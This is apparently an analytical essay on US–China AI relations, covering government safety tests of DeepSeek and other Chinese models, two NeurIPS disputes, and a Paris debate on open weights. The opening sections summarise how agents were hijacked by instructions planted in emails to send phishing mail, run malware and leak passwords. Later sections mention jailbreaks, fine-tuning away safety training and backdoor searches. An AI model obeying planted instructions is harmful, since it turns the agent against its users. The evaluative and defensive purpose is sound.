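The most serious results concerned security. An attacker can hijack an AI agent by planting instructions in an email it reads, if the agent obeys them. CAISI found that agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to obey such instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safety rules, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

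A company choosing a model to handle its customers' email should take these numbers seriously. They show that DeepSeek's models were easy to attack, not that DeepSeek meant harm. A Chinese bank using R1-0528 would be exposed to the same criminals as an American one. Eric Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, points out that CAISI reported no malicious code, backdoors or data theft by the models. That's a fair point, but hidden behavior in a model is hard to find, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring. Tests of a model running on someone else's computers also can't settle the senators' worry about user data, which concerns what DeepSeek does with data that people send to its service.

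*Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the company's poor safeguards to the Communist Party's "desire for speed and influence", but a small safety team or ordinary commercial haste would produce the same result. According to a reaction quoted by Axios, CAISI had confirmed that "PRC models are easier to subvert", although all the Chinese models in the evaluation came from DeepSeek.

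Not all of the findings about DeepSeek's models apply to other Chinese models. CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from another Chinese developer that behaved like DeepSeek's on biology questions but not on hijacking. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. It also withstood attacks tailored to it better than the other open models CAISI tested, though not as well as closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of 10 tasks that involved building software exploits, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

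### Downloaded models and hosted services

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so people can run the models themselves instead of using the company's website or paid service. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI said it had downloaded the weights of the DeepSeek and Z.ai models and run them on its own servers.

This affects the comparison because a hosted service can add safeguards around the model, such as a second program that blocks dangerous requests. For the same report, CAISI tested the safety of the American models with these safeguards on, as the public gets them, and the Chinese models without any, as a company downloading the weights would get them. It warned that tests of the developers' own services might give different results, especially for security. If CAISI also tested the models this way in 2025, some of the gap between 94 and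 8 percent may have come from the American companies' filters rather than the models themselves.

CAISI's choice makes sense for an American company that plans to download DeepSeek, because the company would have no filters unless it added its own. The choice is less relevant to the millions of people who use DeepSeek's app. It would be fairer to compare DeepSeek's weights with those of gpt-oss, and DeepSeek's hosted service with OpenAI's. NIST's announcement combined the American models' results into one figure, so readers could not see how gpt-oss had done on its own.

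DeepSeek does not appear to have responded publicly to the evaluation. It could have run similar attacks on its hosted service and published the results, which would have shown how well its own filters worked. Many leading Chinese developers publish no safety results, so CAISI's numbers go unchallenged even where they are open to question.

### Censorship as a security finding

CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives as the American models. i-HLS, a security news site, reports that CAISI asked 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, and that the pattern held in both English and Chinese. The announcement gave only the ratio, which could mean 4 percent against 1 percent or, much more concerning, 80 percent against 20 percent.

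Researchers outside the US government also found that DeepSeek censors its models. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) cites data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai showing that R1-0528 was DeepSeek's most tightly controlled version up to that time. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1 with a group of mostly Western models on 100 questions about topics sensitive in China. R1's answers differed from the others' in all ten categories. A copy of R1 hosted by Amazon did not show this difference, so DeepSeek's answers about Taiwan can depend on who hosts the model.

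NIST listed censorship alongside the security weaknesses as a possible risk to developers, consumers and national security. A reasonable argument for including it is that a school that built a history tutor on a DeepSeek model might teach children the Chinese Communist Party's account of Tiananmen without knowing it. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025, so over time a foreign government could influence what many people believe.

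Still, grouping censorship with hacking risks under "security" makes censorship look like an attack. A false answer about Tiananmen doesn't let anyone into a computer network, and Chinese companies have to obey content rules at home. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested in November 2025, agreed with about 26 percent of Party talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English, as one would expect if the censorship was meant mainly for Chinese readers. DeepSeek's English answers fit this explanation less well. The censorship can also sometimes be undone. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, and a second model, distilled from it, that acknowledged the camps.

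CAISI tested only for the Chinese government's narratives, so its results could not show whether American models repeat false claims made in Washington. MeriTalk also noted that CAISI had left out Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, which others had found to generate misinformation. A Chinese reader can fairly object to these choices, but that does not make DeepSeek's answer about the camps more accurate.

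Censorship made DeepSeek look dangerous in CAISI's test, but it made DeepSeek look careful in an independent one. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested whether 19 Chinese and Western models would help with information operations, meaning organized attempts to manipulate public opinion. The Chinese models complied less often than most Western ones, which made them look safer. The researchers then tried 50 claims critical of China but factually grounded. DeepSeek V4 Flash had complied with 96 percent of harmless requests, but it complied with only 18 percent of these. V4 Pro's rate fell by 55 percentage points, while ten of the 19 models dropped by less than 10. The researchers concluded that political censorship accounted for part of the Chinese models' apparent caution.

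### The later tests

CAISI's 2026 evaluations explain more of their methods. To combine many benchmarks into one score, it borrows a formula from school testing, where a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together from all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success on a task by ten. It gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time.

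CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results put it level with American models only two months old. Both could be accurate, since the tests were different. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks for its report, while CAISI committed to its list before seeing any results. CAISI's list also included two benchmarks that were not public, so developers were less likely to have trained on them. V4 Pro did much worse on these. On one, which tests translating software between programming languages, it solved 44 percent of the tasks, against 78 percent for GPT-5.5. In mathematics, it nearly matched GPT-5.5.

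The eight-month estimate also depends on CAISI's decision to give five subject areas equal weight. Giving more weight to mathematics and less to hacking would have shortened the gap. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that CAISI's chart showed a widening gap, while an independent index showed a steady one. The two findings may be compatible, because a constant eight-month lag produces a growing gap in scores if models are improving at an increasing rate.

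By July 2026, CAISI had rated GLM-5.2 about level with an American model from December 2025. That month it tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on a test of building exploits, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. The testers had switched off the American companies' extra safeguards to measure the models' full capability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

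The GLM-5.2 report has no section on political content. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, complained to Lutnick in August that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on that subject. He also cited reports that the administration had blocked some of CAISI's assessments and removed CAISI's director after four days. If officials can hold back reports, readers can't tell whether the published ones are typical, even if each is accurate.

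### Making a test credible in both countries

CAISI already follows several good practices. It publishes its settings and checks that it can reproduce some of the developer's own scores. It also tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics using a prompt that the model's developer, Z.ai, had recommended. Without that prompt, the scores would have been 5 to 10 percent lower.

A Chinese expert still has reason to be wary of the organization. NIST's page for the unit under its new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists "U.S. dominance" of international standards among the unit's aims. Chinese developers may also expect to lose customers if they cooperate in good faith. The title of one American policy proposal, Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), starts with testing Chinese models and ends with restricting them.

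Replication would reduce the need to trust CAISI. The British institute's participation helps, but Britain is an American ally. Shanghai AI Lab, which has its own tests for extreme risks, could run the hijacking test on the same versions of DeepSeek, GLM, gpt-oss and GPT-5, with the same safeguards on or off. CAISI and the lab would publish their results on the same day, including any that embarrassed their own countries' companies. A third party could hold any tasks that must stay secret, run them on all the models and release them once they were no longer useful.

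They would also need to test in both languages. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), researchers gave AI agents the same kinds of tasks in English and Chinese. When a malicious user asked for help with fraud, one model passed 56 percent of the English tests and 38 percent of the Chinese ones. The AI systems that graded the answers also disagreed with human graders more often in Chinese. An American laboratory that tested only in English, or relied on unchecked AI grades for the Chinese answers, could therefore miss failures that Chinese users would encounter. The researchers identified the models only by letters, and tests in Washington and Shanghai could do the same so that graders would not know which country's model they were marking.

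## Two disputes at the NeurIPS conference

Anonymity of this kind is already normal at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), perhaps the most important meeting in AI research. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook requires authors to remove anything that identifies them from the papers they submit, so that reviewers judge the work without knowing who wrote it or which country it came from. The protection is imperfect because authors may post the same paper online under their own names, and it applies only to reviewing. Two public disputes about the treatment of Chinese researchers began outside the review process, one over an invited speech in December 2024 and the other over a rule on US sanctions in March 2026.

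The conference dates from 1987, and a nonprofit foundation in California runs it. Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, at NeurIPS in 2017. Researchers submitted more than 21,500 papers in 2025, over twice as many as in 2020, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. The conference usually accepts about one in five, so an accepted paper can help a researcher win a job or a grant. Companies also recruit there. KrASIA reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a leading sponsor in 2025 and had a recruiting booth.

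Chinese researchers are among the conference's largest contributors. The Wire China cites an analysis that found China overtook the United States in papers presented in 2025 and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the top contributor. Many Chinese researchers also work in America. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites studies of leading AI papers that found authors originally from China contributed at least as much to American research as authors from the United States. If NeurIPS drives Chinese researchers away, laboratories in California and Beijing both lose.

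### The keynote of December 2024

On 13 December 2024, Rosalind Picard, a professor at the MIT Media Lab who works on AI and emotion, gave an invited talk called "How to optimize what matters most". One slide quoted a Chinese student whom a top university had allegedly expelled for using AI: "Nobody at my school taught us morals or values." Picard had added a note at the bottom of the slide: "Most Chinese who I know are honest and morally upright." *Prof. Rosalind Picard apologizes for comments at the 2024 NeurIPS conference* (2025), in MIT's student newspaper The Tech, gives the fullest account of what followed.

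In the question period, an audience member asked why Picard had mentioned this student's nationality when her other examples did not mention one. She replied that the student's school had not taught morals, "which meant that it applied to a lot of people there." The questioner asked her to leave the nationality out in future, because including it showed "unconscious bias".

Picard's answer is the best defense of the slide, since she was repeating the student's own complaint. But the student was complaining about a school, and Picard added the nationality. That would have been relevant if she had evidence about Chinese schools in general, such as a comparison of how several countries teach academic honesty. She had only one student, who had a motive to blame the school. The label therefore stereotyped Chinese people, because it only invited the audience to connect dishonesty with being Chinese.

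Her note at the bottom of the slide made this worse. Nobody describing an American student caught cheating would add that most Americans they know are honest, because nobody thinks the case casts doubt on Americans. By vouching for the Chinese people she knew, Picard treated the honesty of Chinese people as an open question. "Most" also leaves room for a dishonest minority, and "who I know" limits the claim to her acquaintances. She may have added the note because she saw that listeners could draw an unfair conclusion, but removing the word "Chinese" would have prevented it.

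All of this could happen without malice, and the questioner, who asked for a reason, heard it, and proposed a specific change, did not accuse Picard of any. Others were harsher after the slide spread online. Furong Huang, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, wrote that Picard's choice perpetuated harmful stereotypes about Chinese scholars. CSPaper's *When Bias Slips the Peer Review Net* names researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta who also objected, and notes that invited talks do not go through peer review.

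The conference apologized on X after the talk. The NeurIPS board and organizers wrote in a longer statement, *Our Commitment to Respect, Inclusivity, and Upholding Our Values* (2024), that Picard had "needlessly singled out Chinese scholars" and broken the code of conduct. They promised to explain the code to future invited speakers. Picard apologized the next day. She wrote in *Dr. Rosalind Picard’s Apology to the NeurIPS Community* that she had taken the nationality off the slide and that her point was "clearly independent of nationality", which conceded the questioner's argument.

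On 16 December, two MIT student groups published an open letter asking for a fuller apology, which gathered 1,166 signatures. Two days later, Picard (2024) wrote in *NeurIPS* that Chinese and Chinese American colleagues often face "deliberate ethnic stereotyping that feeds an atmosphere of mistrust", and apologized for adding to their pain. The Tech reported that she had acknowledged her own example as stereotyping. She came close to saying so in her text, but did not quite do it. The students had also asked MIT's president for a statement, but the administration had not issued one when The Tech published its article in January.

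### The sanctions rule of March 2026

The organizers published the handbook for the 2026 conference on 23 March. They wrote that US law prohibited the foundation from providing "services", including peer review, editing and publishing, to people representing sanctioned institutions, so it could not accept papers from those institutions. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an unsigned analysis from that week, quotes the passage. The handbook linked to a search tool from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers sanctions for the US Treasury. The tool covers several lists, which include the telecoms firm Huawei, a past sponsor of NeurIPS, and the chipmaker SMIC.

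The conference had applied sanctions before, but less conspicuously. According to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper citing the Chinese magazine Caixin, organizers used to handle such cases individually after accepting a paper. Now they were turning authors away at the start.

The China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional society, responded on 25 March. It said NeurIPS was politicizing academic exchange by barring institutions, and it called on Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to the conference or reviewing for it. It threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended venues unless the organizers corrected the rule. Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* reports that the Chinese Association of Automation announced a similar boycott the next day and said it would take NeurIPS off its own list.

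Individual researchers also refused to help. Some Chinese scientists turned down invitations to help oversee the reviewing, The Wire China reported. Tan Zhi Xuan of the National University of Singapore announced on 26 March that she would not review. She had no connection to any listed institution or sanctioned country, but called the policy "absurd" and unfair to researchers. The organizers first replied that the rule concerned the foundation's legal obligations and that they were seeking legal advice, according to WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* (2026).

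The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an influential government-affiliated body for scientists and engineers, had accused the organizers on 26 March of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange. In its *Statement* (2026) on 27 March, CAST said it would stop accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026 and would no longer let scholars applying for its project funding list papers from that conference among their representative achievements.

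Later the same day, the organizers withdrew the wider rule. NeurIPS explained in an apology that the handbook had linked to a tool covering "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than the foundation had to follow. The organizers blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its legal team. The apology was still on the conference's website in late November.

### The difference between the two lists

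The correction limited the ban to people and organizations on the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List, or SDN List. The US government freezes their assets and forbids Americans to do business with them, including providing them with services. It often uses the list against drug traffickers and militant groups.

Huawei and SMIC are on a separate list of companies that Washington associates with China's military, confusingly named the Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List. Americans may not trade these companies' publicly listed securities, but the restriction doesn't cover academic work. For example, an American professor can't buy SMIC shares but may review a paper by a SMIC engineer. The original rule would have barred her from reviewing it.

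News coverage confused the lists too. An AI-generated summary attached to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) described Huawei and SMIC as being on the SDN List. WIRED wrote that the linked database included the Commerce Department's Entity List, an export-restriction list that OFAC does not run. Such mistakes affected how the apology looked, because a researcher in Shenzhen who believed that Huawei was on the SDN List would conclude that the organizers had apologized without changing anything.

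The number of Chinese institutions affected is also uncertain. Global Times and *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) both report 873 Chinese entities, but they attribute the figure to the SDN List. If that is right, the correction did not help any of the 873, and the figure leaves out the companies that the organizers had barred by mistake. The Wire China reports only "dozens" of Chinese entities in the wider database. Neither number is a good measure of the harm to research, because a sanctioned shipping company would never have sent a paper to NeurIPS, while a ban on Huawei alone could have affected many authors and their collaborators elsewhere.

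Even for those on the SDN List, it is unclear whether peer review is a prohibited service. In 2004, OFAC withdrew a ruling that would have required journals to get government permission to edit papers from embargoed countries such as Iran and Cuba. In 2019, the engineering society IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers, and the CCF protested then as well. The Commerce Department resolved that case by explaining that its export rules did not cover peer review. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* points out that OFAC had given no comparable assurance about the SDN List by March 2026 and no court had ruled directly on the question.

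This uncertainty encourages institutions to exclude more people than they have to. A foundation may face penalties for helping a sanctioned organization but usually risks only complaints for rejecting a lawful paper, so a cautious lawyer will prefer the longer list. A computer science professor at an American public university told The Wire China that, in dealing with Chinese colleagues, "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side."

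### A mistake, an exclusion or an opportunity

The evidence mostly supports the organizers' explanation that they made a legal mistake. The law did not require the wider ban. Baptista described the rule as new in *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* and, in a second Reuters report the same day, as an expansion of earlier restrictions that had covered only the SDN List. The organizers' first reply is what one would expect from people who wrongly thought they had no choice. They also had little to gain from excluding Chinese companies. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, said the policy as first written would have been "pointless and self-destructive". The 2026 organizing committee includes people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group.

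The organizers discovered their mistake only after a boycott, and within hours of CAST's penalties. The pressure probably made them act faster, but it doesn't show that the original rule was deliberate, because anger from thousands of colleagues would also prompt people to recheck their legal advice after an honest mistake. Tan's refusal and Zador's remark show that the criticism did not come only from China.

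The CCF's charge of politicization accurately described the rule's effect. Reviewers would have rejected a paper on AI safety unread because its authors worked for Huawei. If the CCF meant that the organizers had set out to serve American policy, it offered no evidence. Paul Triolo, the consultant on Chinese technology policy, told WIRED that some American officials do want the two countries' scientists to work separately, especially in AI. He also said that attracting Chinese researchers to NeurIPS serves American interests. Neither remark connects those officials to the handbook.

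CAST's response had the same defect as the rule it opposed. It denied funding credit to papers because of where they appeared, so a Chinese scientist could be worse off for publishing excellent work at NeurIPS. CAST softened this by still recognizing the academic influence of such papers if a Chinese scientific society evaluated them fairly. It could also argue that a boycott requires some sacrifice to work, and this one seems to have worked. That is a reasonable defense of the penalties until 27 March, but a weaker defense of keeping them afterwards.

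Chinese scientific bodies also had an interest in drawing researchers to conferences at home. CAST said from the start that it would redirect the NeurIPS money to reputable domestic conferences or to international ones that respected Chinese scholars' rights. A scientist involved in a Chinese AI conference told The Wire China anonymously that, in the following weeks, national bodies including CAST asked the organizers of such conferences how they could become more competitive.

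This shows that CAST used the dispute, but not that it wanted one. Even an organization with no ambitions for domestic venues would have reason to look for alternatives after learning that a foreign foundation could exclude major Chinese companies without warning. Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist then on the NeurIPS organizing committee, wrote that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others." His role makes it hard to dismiss him as hostile to the conference.

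### What lasted after the correction

The Wire China reported in April that CAST still refused to recognize NeurIPS 2026 papers after the apology. A Chinese scientist who had been an area chair, overseeing a group of reviewers, said many of his peers had decided not to submit because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. Another researcher, whose collaborators worked in several regions and companies, was still undecided. The status of the other countermeasures is less clear. The CCF had threatened to delist NeurIPS if the organizers did not correct the rule, but it had also demanded equal rights for all institutions, and those on the SDN List remained barred.

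The handbook also became less informative. Just after the correction, the organizers stated that they would consider papers from institutions not on the SDN List. By April, the eligibility section was a single line referring readers to the "U.S. State Department Guidelines", although the Treasury keeps the SDN List. That line was still there in November. Newspaper reports gave a clearer answer to whether an engineer at SMIC, for example, could submit a paper.

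No attendance figures exist yet, because the conference opens in Sydney on 6 December, with smaller sites in Atlanta and Paris from 9 December. The closest available figure is the 477 proposals NeurIPS received for workshops, the specialized meetings held alongside the main program. That is significantly more than in 2025, but NeurIPS did not break the proposals down by country, and the total could easily have risen despite a Chinese boycott. If Chinese organizers had supplied a fifth of the 2025 proposals and half of them stayed away this time, the total would still have grown as long as everyone else submitted over 12.5 percent more.

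Attendance figures will be hard to interpret because Chinese researchers who struggle to get American visas may find Sydney easier to reach than San Diego. The share of accepted papers from mainland Chinese institutions would be a better measure, especially if compared with the share at ICML and ICLR, similar conferences that had no such dispute in 2026. If the share fell only at NeurIPS, that would suggest the boycott had an effect.

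The wider separation began before the NeurIPS rule. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analyzed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that AI partnerships between the two countries peaked in 2019. American scientists also blame visa restrictions and the China Initiative, the first Trump administration's program against economic espionage, which ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage. Sanctions add to the separation by making ordinary past contacts look risky. United Daily News describes a doctoral student in the United States who interned at a Chinese institution before Washington sanctioned it and later ran into unofficial barriers when he looked for work in the US.

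### How each dispute was corrected

The two corrections took about the same time. Picard apologized the day after her talk and again four days later, and the organizers withdrew the wider sanctions rule four days after publishing it and two days after the CCF's first protest. Picard could fix the entire problem herself by deleting one word, but the organizers could undo only the part they had added, because they had no power over the SDN List. CAST was also not obliged to lift its penalties in response to their apology.

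A listener questioned Picard in person before anyone had organized a campaign, and she had to give her reasons on the spot. The foundation, by contrast, published its rule and then faced public statements that demanded a correction and called for a boycott. It could have first shown a draft to the organizing committee, whose members were "particularly saddened to learn" of the miscommunication, or to the CCF, which had fought over a similar rule in 2019, and either would probably have asked why Huawei was on the list.

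CAST could have done more to reward the correction, for instance by saying in March what the organizers would have to do for conference papers to count again. Its penalties apply only to the 2026 conference, so it will have to decide whether to renew them for 2027.

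## Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio in Paris: one debate, two accounts

On 10 February 2025, two months after the NeurIPS keynote, Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio disagreed in public about whether releasing an AI model for anyone to download makes it safer. Fu had been China's ambassador to Britain and a vice foreign minister before she moved to Tsinghua University. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and professor at the Université de Montréal, shared the Turing Award for research that underlies today's AI.

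Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, how it might cause harm and how to reduce the risks. Governments asked for the review at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England, and Britain published the first full edition in January 2025. That edition drew on 100 experts from 33 countries and intergovernmental organizations and made no policy recommendations, according to *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025).

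Fu and Bengio met at a forum that the Tony Blair Institute held alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. Alondra Nelson, who had advised the Biden administration on AI, sat on the same panel.

### The argument over open models

Fu argued that open-source AI gives people "better opportunities to detect and solve problems", according to BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*. She added that the big companies' lack of transparency "makes people nervous". Bengio objected that criminals could misuse open-source AI too, but conceded that people could spot safety problems more easily in DeepSeek than in ChatGPT.

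Both speakers talked about "open source", but DeepSeek's release was narrower, with the model's weights but not the data and code used to train it. The BBC overstated the case when it explained open source as meaning that "everyone can see how they work", because nobody can read a model's numerical weights line by line and find a mistake, as a programmer can with source code.

Outsiders can still learn a lot from a model's weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) compares what researchers can establish with open and closed models. A company can change a closed model without telling anyone. On one test of identifying prime numbers, the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60 percent. Companies also add hidden instructions and filters to closed models, so a researcher can't tell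 which part of the system produced an answer. Someone with the weights can keep a fixed copy, run it without those additions, and examine its internal calculations.

Some researchers search the weights for backdoors, hidden behaviors that a secret trigger switches on. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes one approach that looks for unusual patterns in the weights without running the model. An American who suspects a backdoor in DeepSeek can therefore look for one, although finding nothing would not prove that there is none. Weights also don't come with a record of the training data, so examining them alone could not settle the dispute over distillation, although researchers are developing ways to infer whether one model learned from another.

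The evidence supports Fu's claim about detecting problems better than her claim about solving them. OpenAI can correct ChatGPT for all its users at once, whereas DeepSeek can publish a corrected model but can't make anyone install it or recall the faulty copies. However, a hospital that runs its own copy of DeepSeek can fix a problem without waiting for the company.

Good evidence also supports Bengio's objection. An attacker can undo a model's safety training by training it further on a small number of harmful examples, and can even get the model to write them. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) adds that attacks developed on an open model sometimes work on closed ones, so one company's openness may make other companies' models less safe.

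Developers can make misuse harder by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that this protects against harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defenses added later. It helps less if a criminal gives the model the missing information, such as by connecting it to a library of documents. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, it tested them by deliberately retraining them for harmful purposes, and reported that they did not reach its thresholds for high capability. This kind of test addresses Bengio's concern directly, but only for the models tested.

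To decide whether to release a model, a developer would need to estimate its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. If criminals can get the same help elsewhere, one more release adds little risk. But small risks from many releases can add up, and open models are improving quickly. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. With a seven-month lag, a hacking ability that a company withholds in April could be available for download by November. This gives Bengio's objection more weight now than it had in February 2025, unless defenders can use the same models to repair their systems first.

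### A Chinese framework that accepts both points

In November 2026, Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai published guidelines that incorporate much of what both speakers had argued. In the guidelines, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) list independent scrutiny among the benefits of openness and warn that nobody can reverse a release. They recommend treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because anyone can remove its protections.

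They also describe how Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners tested it first, then other customers could use it through Z.ai's service, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gives outsiders a chance to find faults while Z.ai can still fix them for everyone. Z.ai helped write this account, so an independent one from the security partners would be useful.

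The framework contains one error that favors openness. Tse and colleagues cite the 2026 safety report for the claim that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk. But Bengio and colleagues said this only of models "not capable enough to be dangerous", and the framework is about the most capable ones. An American reader could point this out by putting the two sentences side by side, without speculating about whether Z.ai's commercial interests played a part.

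### What the BBC and Tsinghua reported

The BBC wrote in its headline that Fu "clashes" with Bengio, and in the story that she "poked fun" at his safety report and that the two had "heated exchanges". But it quoted nothing angry from either speaker. In the remarks it quoted, Fu thanked Bengio for the "very, very long" document and said that the Chinese translation ran to about 400 pages and she hadn't finished it. According to a summary of the summit from AI for Good, a United Nations platform, she suggested "TL:DR", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read".

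Fu's center, Tsinghua CISS, published its own account, *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), five days after the panel. It calls the session a "lively discussion" and omits the jokes about length. It also reports Fu's praise, which the BBC left out, for a passage in the safety report about how governments and societies would decide the path AI takes.

The two accounts also describe one of Fu's remarks differently. According to the BBC, she "had a dig" at the name "AI Safety Institute" when she explained why China had called its body a network. According to Tsinghua CISS, someone had asked her why China had no such institute, and she answered that a network allowed everyone to take part. She may have answered with a joke, but readers who don't know about the question are more likely to think she was trying to provoke.

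Tsinghua's center also left out Fu's frankest comment, that the Chinese "move faster" but "it's full of problems". The BBC reported that she regretted the effect of US–China tensions on AI safety, but omitted that she blamed Washington for them. Its account therefore made Fu seem ruder to Bengio and gentler on the United States than Tsinghua's did.

Even Tsinghua's Chinese and English accounts differ. Tsinghua CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), the Chinese version, describes the discussion as serious but also humorous and lively, which fits the BBC's report of jokes. In it, Fu defends open source "at the present stage", a qualification missing from the English version. She also attributes the worrying, opaque models to big companies "in some countries", while the English version mentions only "some large companies". Chinese readers thus got a more cautious defense of openness and a more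 pointed comparison between countries.

Despite these differences, the BBC and Tsinghua's center agree on the exchange about open models, including Bengio's objection and his concession. *Ex-Chinese diplomat* (2025), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives Fu's case for open source but never mentions Bengio. Readers of that story alone would not know that anyone on the panel had disagreed with her. The BBC's word "heated" could be accurate, since its reporter may have heard irritation that doesn't come across in the quotations, but the published words give little support for it.

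### Where Fu turned to blame

Someone on the panel asked Fu about relations between China and the United States. She replied that "consistent US efforts to block China's technological progress" had poisoned the atmosphere for cooperation. It was reasonable for her to bring up American policy, since the question was political and the chip controls were real. But she blamed only the United States for the trouble, and her complaint was irrelevant to whether outsiders find more faults in open models.

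She then called geopolitical interference a third level of concern about AI safety, after the risks from using AI and those from its future development. Tension between governments can make AI more dangerous, for example by discouraging them from warning each other about accidents. But once geopolitics counts as a safety risk, a complaint about export controls can pass for a statement about safety. An American could likewise list Chinese military policy as a safety risk, and the two could then spend a whole safety meeting on these disputes without discussing any AI models.

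A few days later, Fu (2025) repeated the complaint in a newspaper column, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*. She also wrote that Bengio "had reservations" about open source, and she reported his argument about misuse, which is the main objection to her view, along with his concession.

### How they criticized each other

Fu and Bengio criticized each other's arguments about open models. Fu made a claim specific enough for Bengio to answer. He named a harm she had not addressed, then agreed with her on part of the question, using a Chinese model as his example. In Tsinghua's account, Fu also acknowledges that open source carries risks. The BBC doesn't report this, so she may have added it afterwards.

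Neither speaker is reported to have accused the other of bad faith, although each could have. Bengio could have said that Fu was promoting DeepSeek for her country's benefit. Open models have since become a geopolitical position for China, and about 70 percent of the derivative models on Hugging Face build on Chinese ones, according to the Trivium China Podcast. Fu could have said that warnings about open models protect American companies that sell closed ones. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute made a version of that argument in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, though he thought many of the safety concerns were "very genuinely held". Fu's remark about the opacity of the "giants" came closest to such an accusation, but it concerned what those companies disclose, not why Bengio disagreed with her.

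Opinions on open models don't divide neatly by country, so stereotyping would have misled a listener here. *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent has called for more American open-source models to counter China.

The exchange would have been more useful if it had gone on longer. Bengio could have asked Fu for an example of a flaw that outsiders had found in an open model and that was then fixed, and Fu could have asked him for an example of a crime that an open model had made possible and a closed one would have prevented. The US government's tests of DeepSeek later that year gave both some support. Because anyone could download the models, independent testers could measure how weak their safeguards were, but criminals could also exploit that weakness.

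### Whether Fu was doing diplomacy

A skeptic could dismiss all this by saying that a former vice foreign minister on a panel is still doing diplomacy. The setting supports that view. One guest at the forum wrote, in the University of York's *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem*, of perhaps never having been in the presence of so many current and former ministers. Two days later Fu led a group of Chinese scholars who met French journalists, according to China Daily's *Cooperation key to global AI development* (2025). Her call for "mutual respect, peaceful coexistence, and win-win cooperation" is also standard language in Chinese diplomacy.

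Fu was probably doing diplomacy, at least in part, but any researcher with enough computing power can test this claim on a downloaded model without trusting her. Her motives matter more for claims outsiders can't check, such as her statement that Chinese scientists and their foreign peers broadly agree about safety.

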